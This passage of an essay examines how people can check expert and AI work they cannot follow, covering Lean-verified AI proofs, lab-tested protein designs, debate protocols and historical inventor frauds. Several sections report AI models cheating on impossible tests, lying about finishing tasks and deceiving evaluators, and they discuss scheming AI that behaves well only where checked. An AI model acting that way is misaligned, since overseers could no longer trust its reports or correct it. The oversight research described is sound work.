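| Reversal rate | 28% | 12% |

The second court makes three times as many mistakes as the first, but its reversal rate is less than half the first court's. This matters for real patent cases because, in the period Moore studied, appeals judges reconsidered the meaning of a patent from scratch but deferred to jurors on questions of fact.

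For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided. The judges agreed with the jury about 78% of the time, and about as often when the evidence was difficult as when it was easy. So jurors probably did not get confused whenever a case became complicated. But a judge and jury can agree and both be wrong, especially about science that neither understands.

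Researchers can measure judges' mistakes directly if they write the evidence themselves, because they know where its flaws are. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a description of a study that an expert wanted to present in a harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about one with a serious flaw, such as the lack of a control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one.

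In 2009 McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez ran a similar test with 248 people eligible for jury service. These mock jurors rated the study lower when it had no control group, but they did not notice two subtler problems, a confound (a difference between the groups besides the one under study) and an experimenter who could have influenced the results.

Those jurors had no opposing expert to point out the flaw. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether one would help. Their mock jurors read the transcript of a criminal trial in which a defence expert described either sound or flawed research. Some also read a reply from a prosecution expert, which was either general or explained what was wrong with the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read either reply were more sceptical of the defence expert, whether his research was sound or flawed, and they convicted more often. Even the specific reply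 did not help them distinguish sound research from flawed research.

The participants only read a transcript, so real jurors, who watch the cross-examination and discuss it afterwards, may do better. But in this experiment, when the research was sound, the opposing expert made participants doubt a witness who was right.

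## Checking AI work that people cannot follow: methods and results

Jurors usually judge work that a human expert did and can explain. By 2026, AI systems were producing proofs, molecules and research plans that nobody had yet worked through, and people had to decide which to accept. They could be most confident in results they could test without following the reasoning behind them.

### A counterexample anyone can check

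The Jacobian conjecture was a famous open problem about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The conjecture was that if such a map is reversible near every point, so that it never sends two nearby points to the same place, then the whole map must be reversible.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The mathematician Terence Tao printed the whole formula in a post on his blog What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), and called the verification "extremely quick".

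A reader first has to check that the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume near a point, is −2 everywhere. Because it is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. The reader then has to check that the points (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−¼, 0, 0), which means that the landing place alone doesn't show where a point started. The map's last coordinate, for example, is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. It is zero at the first point because *x* = 0, at the second because 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and at the third because −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0.

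Finding the map was far harder. About 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to find it. He also gave a simpler explanation of why the map works. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and most cubics split into three linear factors, so three different pairs of factors produce the same cubic. Mathematicians could accept the counterexample before they had this explanation.

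### How a proof checker works

Few proofs can be reduced to a page of arithmetic. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes eventually ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the usual remedy is a formal proof, which breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one.

Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. An author writes a statement and its proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, regardless of the author's reputation or tone. For example, to conclude Q from P, the author must supply a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q.

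This is especially useful when an AI makes a great many attempts. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical papers, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model, and 63% of those results were full solutions.

When most attempts are wrong, even referees who rarely pass a bad proof will let some through. A proof-checking kernel without bugs would pass no bad proofs, however many the model tried. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, notes that the three withdrawn papers shared a sign error and had no Lean code.

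On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture says, roughly, that waves can focus very intensely but not for long, so at a typical moment they are much less focused than at the worst one. Yang (2026) explains in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* that the proof relies on a newly constructed differential equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a central problem in geometry and analysis, in every dimension. Mathematicians had previously proved local smoothing only in two dimensions.

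OpenAI had a Lean proof the next day, and only then asked outside experts how to organise work on the result. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes this manuscript and two others as "a form of raw research data", and in it OpenAI asked experts to form groups to understand them. One of the others, on the mathematical foundations of the theory of quarks, had no Lean proof, so OpenAI asked a group of physicists to review it.

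A person who receives a Lean proof from an AI needs to check more than the mark that shows Lean has accepted it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs that may be written to deceive. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add a convenient axiom, but a single command lists every axiom a proof depends on, including any gaps.

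For the strictest check, the user writes the statement in her own file and the AI supplies only the proof. A program called comparator checks that the AI has proved exactly that statement, with the same definitions. It builds the proof in a sealed-off part of the computer, where malicious code should do no harm, and passes it to several independently written kernels. The extra kernels are a sensible precaution because Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

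### What people still have to check

A proof assistant's kernel can establish that a proof proves a statement, but a person has to check that it is the statement people care about. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a small mistake, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of at least 3. In Lean, these numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

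Lean accepts this statement as meaningful, but nobody can prove it, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof that established nothing about Fermat's equation.

An expert can usually spot such mistakes in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena Project counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most complicated groups. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system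 proved the theorem. This makes sense for a complete list, because a wrong entry would probably leave out a group that exists, making the theorem false and so impossible to prove. A proof would be poor evidence for the definitions if a mistake in them could make the theorem easier to prove.

A Lean proof may also cover less than its accompanying paper. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have wrongly assumed that it did.

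In early December 2026, OpenAI released another case, a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model found a space that has the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere but is not smoothly equivalent to it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem establishes one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim. The Lean proof also reaches its conclusion by a different route from the main paper.

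Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a similar mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Lean version still proves the theorem if its formal statement is right, but it gives no assurance about the written argument. They also show that no algorithm can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because it would have to resolve every ambiguity. That result covers all possible texts, but a mathematician may have no trouble comparing one short statement with its translation.

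Some users cannot check a formal proof on their own computers. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, the proof ran to 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory when he tried to check it, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Other specialists trust that the check has been done. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum computing in 2016, and OpenAI's model later proved the stronger one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the new proof was correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization", though he had not yet digested the proof.

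Formal checking compares well with human refereeing. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

### Proteins in the laboratory

A laboratory can test a protein design by making the protein and measuring whether it binds to its target, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes proteins based on designs by the company's general-purpose GPT-6.2 model. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The proteins showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

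A success rate of 11% can be very useful here because the laboratory can discard the failures, though it would be far too low for a proof. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, a researcher who tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. She does not need to know why the model produced a particular shape. She would need many more tests before using the protein as a medicine, since it could bind to its target without helping a patient, or bind to other things as well.

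### Debate, step by step

Many questions have neither a formal statement nor a quick laboratory test. For these, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite answers before a less able judge, as follows:

1. The judge asks a question, and each AI gives an answer.
2. The AIs take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
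3. After a fixed number of turns, the judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty. Over many debates, training makes both better at winning.

The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In one of its examples, one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other a holiday in Bali. The first AI says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. The traveller can check how long the express service takes without knowing anything about Alaska or Bali.

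In theory, debate could let a judge settle questions far beyond what she could work out alone. Suppose she must decide whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts ten turns, with ten options at each turn. Working alone, she might have to examine ten billion possible games. If two AIs play against each other perfectly, she only has to see who wins a single game. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge who can make only quick checks solve the same very large class of problems that interactive proofs can.

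Their proof assumes that the AIs can find the best moves, however much computing that takes, that the original question breaks down into small points, and that the judge makes no mistake about the one left at the end. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras weakened the assumption about computing power by designing debates that an honest AI can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if a dishonest opponent has vastly more, provided that the reasoning can be laid out in steps the judge can check.

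### What happened when people tried it

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified the digit correctly far more often when the debaters chose the pixels than when they were chosen at random.

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They asked judges multiple-choice questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), used AI debaters on similar questions, with both people and weaker AI models as judges.

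| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Classifier that saw six pixels | 59% (random pixels) | 89% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker AI models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This was encouraging, because one might have expected more persuasive debaters to do more harm.

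However, the judges in the story experiments were at a disadvantage only because the researchers had hidden the text from them; they could have understood it if they had read it. Debaters could also quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they had some facts to rely on. Someone judging an argument in advanced physics may see all the evidence and still not understand it.

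Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this work to questions in mathematics, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat a single adviser who was assigned a side at random. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the text, but the results of that comparison were mixed when the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

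*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested people who already had strong opinions about COVID-19. They were up to about ten percentage points more accurate after hearing two opposing AIs than after hearing one adviser. People who had started out sceptical of mainstream views most needed help, but their gain was much smaller.

Oversight may also fail because the judge is much less capable than the AI. Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They estimated that a judge would succeed in their debate game about 52% of the time against an AI rated 400 points higher, and less often as the gap grew. In chess, a 400-point gap makes the stronger player roughly a ten-to-one favourite. In three other oversight games, the judge's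 estimated success rate at the same gap was between 9% and 14%.

### Arguments with a mistake nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another weakness of debate in 2020. A dishonest debater can present an argument with 100 plausible steps, knowing that one must be wrong but not which. The honest debater may not be able to find the error either. He can tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could make the same vague objection to a sound argument, so the judge cannot tell the flawed argument from the sound one.

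In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new debate design in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover must then say where those probabilities are too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the disputed points.

The estimator no longer has to find the bad step. It can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right, which, if the steps are independent, leaves only a 37% chance that all of them are right. A prover that does not know where the mistake is will struggle to show that any of the estimates is wrong.

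The guarantee depends on stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not add up to a large error in the conclusion. Many true claims rest on a long chain in which every step matters, and this assumption would exclude them unless someone found a more robust argument. A long proof is an example, though it could be checked in Lean instead.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing debate methods can combine many pieces of evidence whose errors are connected. Ten safety tests that share a flaw can all wrongly clear a dangerous AI, just as ten advisers who rely on the same report can all repeat its error. Debating each test separately might reveal nothing wrong with any of them, and the judge would still have to work out how much the tests had in common.

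### Judging which research is worth doing

Combining evidence is part of the larger problem of judging what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, for which experts cannot easily say what counts as success. They contrast these with crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that people systematically misjudge, because training an AI to please human reviewers will then leave the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.

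Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to measure how well AI models judge AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores. In the final test, a model has to say which proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs on which they had felt strongly confident.

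The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it.

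These scores show that the models do not share the researchers' preferences, but not that the researchers were right. A model with better judgement than the researchers could score badly. Nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which one in each pair turned out better. Discussion can raise agreement by correcting mistakes, or by leading people to give way to whoever argues most forcefully.

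*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models chose many of the same problems but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected chance of success. A lay reader who judged the proposals by how well they were written would therefore overrate the AI ones.

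*TasteVal* (2026) scored research judgement by results instead. Models and human experts chose which experiments to run on eight AI research tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The tasks differ too much from those in TASTE for a direct comparison, but the difference in results suggests that models have better judgement on problems where experiments soon show who was right.

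### Alignment research with a score

Automated alignment research has also gone best where someone could measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that already had public tests, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with requests designed to get round a model's safeguards.

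AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and checked the model's scores. It then tried to improve those scores while preserving the model's general abilities. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one each method closed. For example, a method that raised a score from 60% to 90% would close three quarters of the gap.

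For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods, and starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not help.

An agent that sees its score repeatedly may learn to do well on the test without fixing the fault, so Chen and colleagues also used a test that the agents had not trained against. The improvements carried over to that test, to longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents did more than exploit the original tests, though all the checks measured faults that people already knew how to look for.

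In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) argues that people should give measurable tasks even to AIs they do not trust, and spend their own time deciding what is worth measuring. People would still have to judge whether a fix that works today will work on a much more capable model, which no existing test can show.

### When the AI games the test

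A test is useful only if the AI does the task instead of faking a pass. Researchers can measure cheating by setting a task with no honest solution, so that any pass must be dishonest. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of cases.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, based on 25 scenarios. The last column below shows how a given rate could affect a buyer who checks only whether the work passed a test. It assumes that honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time and that cheating always works.

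| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Share of passes that would be cheats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 89% |

Even a fairly low cheating rate can make the results of a hard test unreliable. Honest attempts usually fail while cheating usually succeeds, so cheats can make up a large share of the passes. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time instead, only about 5% of Claude Fable 5.2's passes would be cheats. The published cheating rates may also be too low, since testers can count only the cheating they notice.

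## What carries over from inventors to AI systems, and what does not

An AI agent that fakes a passing test is doing much the same thing that Honauer probably did with his crucible, so the checks that caught dishonest inventors may also catch dishonest AI systems. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, has made a broader case for learning from the past. Scalable oversight has to reward AI systems for telling truths that no human can yet verify. Hubinger points out that people doing science have repeatedly discovered truths that nobody knew at the start, and asks how they managed it.

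Part of Hubinger's answer is what he calls outcome signals. People can see which ideas solve a practical problem or correctly predict an experiment's result. He also credits scientists who cared about a problem, worked on it for years and shared their results, and markets, where people pay for a promising idea before anyone has seen the outcome. He thinks less of peer review, because researchers who try to please reviewers learn to produce results that look interesting, whether or not they are true.

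The history of inventions supports Hubinger's view of outcome signals. Trials at Rainhill and Fort Myer showed whether the locomotives and the Wright brothers' airplane worked. Markets were less reliable, and Theranos's investors lost money on a blood-testing technology that did not work as claimed. Hubinger also concedes that outcome signals reward people for discovering a truth but not for sharing it. Murano's glassmakers, for example, profited by keeping their methods secret.

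Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives a more specific reason for hope: evaluating something is often easier than producing it. A spectator can see who won a chess game without being able to play as well as the winner. A programmer can confirm a bug someone else pointed out far more easily than she could have found it. Leike admits exceptions, such as secret codes, which are much easier to write than to break.

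Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, wants to extend this advantage in levels. At the first level, people train an AI on tasks they can judge unaided. At the second, they use that AI to help judge harder tasks, for example by having it look for bugs in a program too long for them to check. An AI trained at the second level then helps them judge tasks at the third. He says the hard part is knowing which level a task belongs to, and therefore when to trust the assistant.

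He claims that alignment research is also easier to evaluate than to produce, because otherwise researchers could not convince colleagues of good ideas that those colleagues had not thought of themselves. This is a good argument that experts can judge some of one another's work. But judging a siege crane was surely easier than designing one, and the Rhodians still got it wrong. It is also much easier to confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out than to confirm that no serious flaws remain, which is what people need to know before they rely on an AI.

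### The client who cannot tell

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, is far more pessimistic. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Wentworth argues that a client who doesn't understand a subject cannot pick out a real expert and may misunderstand what the expert says. Worse, the client won't notice when the work has failed, so he can't correct it by trial and error.

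Karl of Hesse-Kassel, who vouched for Bessler's wheel even after looking inside it, fits this description well.

Critics of Wentworth's argument answered that people routinely succeed in hiring others to do work they could not do themselves. The head of Boeing, for example, could not design a whole airliner. Wentworth replied that in most such cases the buyer could have done the work, or is buying a fairly standard product whose makers other experts can hold to account. Buyers who need something new often do badly. His uncle, who is in the septic business, paid for an app to keep track of his customers and got a slow, buggy mess. One critic pointed out that the uncle did notice the app was bad. But he had to pay for a whole app to find out whether a developer was any good, and he could not afford to keep trying.

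Another critic suggested that a buyer needs no expertise if a layman can see whether the project has succeeded, the promised reward is believable and somebody is capable of doing the work. President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon, without knowing how to build a rocket. The US Army bought its first aeroplane on similar terms. But the critic agreed that nobody could yet reliably verify that an AI was aligned, so the two sides disagreed less than it seemed.

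Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. Count Wolfgang's experience suggests that it does, up to a point. The count knew enough chemistry to expose the Duke of Württemberg's "fixed silver", but he still lost more than a hundred gulden to Polhaimer.

### Do the old conditions hold?

The historical checks depended on conditions that AI systems meet to very different degrees.

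| Check | Condition it relied on | Does the condition hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-answer test | The judge knows an answer that the claimant cannot find out | Often for solved problems, but not for the new ones people most want solved |
| Expert advice | The experts make different mistakes | Only partly, since copies of one AI share their mistakes |
| Punishment | The claimant fears the penalty | Doubtful for the AI, but true of the company that sells it |
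| Target set in advance | The result appears in time, and failure does limited harm | Yes for much software and science, but not for the safety of a very powerful AI |
| Small trial | The full-size version will behave like the small one | Nobody knows |
| Rebuilding | A stranger can follow the description without the inventor's help | Yes for most computer experiments |

Rebuilding an invention to test it is the method that carries over best to AI systems. A second team can run the same code on the same data and check whether they get the same result, though they will still have to decide what it means. This is much easier than copying Harrison's watch.

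Answers are harder to keep secret from an AI, because it may have read them during training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after an AI's training data ends, so that people know the results but the AI does not. Information can also leak in ways a human judge would not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The test is no longer blind if the AI being tested can read that name.

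Overseers can use hidden answers to test the reviewers too. Leike recommends taking a real answer from an AI, secretly adding a subtle flaw, and showing each reviewer either the original or the altered version. Some reviewers work alone and others have an AI assistant, so comparing the two groups shows whether the assistant helps. When his colleagues tried this with text summaries, reviewers found more flaws if they had AI-written critiques.

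Planted flaws can also be used to estimate roughly how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted flaws and also find 20 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers are catching 80% of them, so there were about 25 and five remain. If real flaws are only half as easy to find, the reviewers are catching 40%, so there were about 50 and 30 remain. A planted flaw may stand out because the edit looks unnatural, so the estimate of five could be far too low.

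Punishment works differently on an AI. A duke hoped that the sight of a gallows would deter an alchemist from fraud, whereas a penalty in training changes the AI so that the penalised behaviour becomes less likely. If reviewers catch only clumsy deception, the penalty may leave the AI still deceptive but harder to catch. Governments can still deter the companies that build AI systems, since companies can lose money and customers.

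### Outcomes that come too late

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why a measured target may be of little use for alignment. The most direct test of a drug is to give it to patients, but they may die. A petri dish test is safe but may not predict the drug's effect in patients. Commercial work offers many steps between these extremes. For example, a company can let an AI trade with pretend money, then real money, and learn a good deal from losses it can afford.

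Parliament could send Harrison's watch to Jamaica for a trial because a ship with a bad watch could still navigate in the old way. Someone would have to release a very powerful AI to find out directly whether it would turn against people, and there might be no similar fallback if it did.

Researchers therefore test weaker AI systems and hope the results carry over to stronger ones, as Rhodes did with Callias's model. These tests find problems. In his later essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on the tests meant to check its code, and that OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations. He still thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

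Hubinger is more cautious in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he calls the misbehaviour researchers have met so far the easy version of the alignment problem, because people could easily verify that those systems were misbehaving. An engineer can calculate how a crane's load and strength change with its size, and so can tell when a scale model will give misleading results. Nobody has an equally reliable rule for how an AI's honesty changes as it becomes more capable.

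### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

The mistakes that training on human approval leaves behind can make even an AI that is not scheming look more reliable than it is.

Suppose an AI makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, and the AI does the same amount of work again.

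| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 90 |
| Errors that reviewers find | 105 | 14 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 95 | 81 |

The reviewers find 87% fewer errors and may conclude that the AI has become very reliable. But the number of errors they miss has fallen by only about a seventh, so their trust in the AI may have grown much faster than the AI has improved.

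The real effect could be better or worse than this. An AI that learns to avoid obvious errors may become more careful in general and make fewer subtle ones too. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that continued training may make the remaining errors steadily harder to spot. Reviewers may also have to hurry, because AI systems can produce research faster than people can read it.

Inventors also adapted to their judges. Bessler could learn from each sceptical visitor which part of the wheel to leave visible. But he met a limited number of sceptics, while the same kind of reviewer can judge an AI's work many thousands of times during training.

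### Ten papers with one assumption

A prince who distrusted an assayer's report could turn to a second assayer. An overseer who distrusts an AI's research can similarly ask a second copy of the AI to check it, but both copies have the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how an AI responds, so they are likely to miss the same things. Different AI systems can also share mistakes if their makers trained them on similar data.

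Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a new AI is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Some invented numbers show how much it matters if papers rely on the same theory. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% before anyone did the research, and each paper would clear an honest AI every time and a scheming one 30% of the time. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 680,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all the papers is wrong, in which case every paper will clear the AI whether or not it is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

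An overseer could make the shared assumptions easier to see by asking for a few decisive experiments instead of many papers. But if an AI chooses the experiments, the overseer has to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

People share mistaken assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned it after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They had time to find their mistake, and it did no great harm in the meantime.

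### What no prince could do

Overseers of AI also have some advantages that Karl lacked. They can save a copy of an AI and run it again from exactly the same starting point, so it cannot learn from the last test. The saved copy also means that nobody can end the investigation by smashing the machine, as Bessler did. Horowitz could surprise Bonassoli with a bent ruler only once, but an overseer can repeat an equivalent test hundreds of times on an AI that has never seen it.

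Repeating a test is good at exposing rare misbehaviour. If an AI cheats in 2% of runs, a single run will probably look clean, but 200 runs have a 98% chance of including at least one cheat. This works only if the overseer can recognise cheating and the runs resemble the situations in which the AI will work.

She can also ask several copies the same question separately. If their answers contradict one another, at least one must be wrong, but she learns less if they agree.

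The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a textbook on string theory by trying to follow its claims, or by asking about the authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that Bob could invent it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

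Judges of inventions often considered what a fraud would require. Honauer could not have afforded the gold to fake a month's target, and nobody was likely to hide inside Bessler's drum for weeks. Those frauds were implausible because people knew roughly what a person could afford or endure. People know much less about the limits of an advanced AI, which can write a detailed false report with about as little effort as a true one.

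Evaluating the process can help when the output is too hard to judge. Carlsmith describes people who can check physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They could train an AI on level one and see whether it does well on level two, which would be some evidence of how well it would do on level three. A scheming AI could spoil this test by behaving well wherever people can check.

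Overseers can also look inside an AI. Carlsmith notes that researchers can directly read and change an AI's internal state, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, and this makes him more hopeful about understanding AIs. But an inspection helps only someone who knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines a user who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. An expert inspects the model and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The expert's boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, although nothing in the inspection suggests that the answer is true.

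### Research that people can only argue about

Carlsmith thinks that some alignment research will be much harder to check than the rest. In the easiest cases, people only have to see whether a number has improved, such as how often an AI cheats. In ordinary science, they have to interpret results, but they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, they can do neither, so they can only think and argue. His examples include philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where people have disagreed for a long time and progress has been less clear than in the sciences.

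He classifies research by how people can check it, not by how much thought it took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it would not count as conceptual research in his sense, because astronomers could test its predictions. Much of the work of identifying how a future AI might become dangerous does count, as long as nobody can test it.

One critic objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The critic had found two figures for how long brain cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The critic's explanation was that one experiment had instead measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replied that someone has to think of this explanation, but others can then test it.

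Experiments also limit what a dishonest researcher can get away with. Carlsmith asks whether Einstein could have deliberately led physics down the wrong path while his colleagues were watching for it. He expects people to disagree, but thinks sabotage would be harder in physics than in a field that relies only on arguments.

He therefore proposes to automate the testable research first. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on debate, detecting scheming and reading an AI's internal state. People would then have better checks by the time they needed help with conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

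Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the testable research can be separated so neatly. Someone who has tested a weaker AI must still judge what the result implies about a stronger one before anyone can safely use it. Carlsmith accepts that errors here could be unusually harmful. If an AI makes a mistake while helping to build a more capable model, the training run may fail and the company can try again, but it may not get a second attempt if the mistake is in an argument that a dangerous model is safe.
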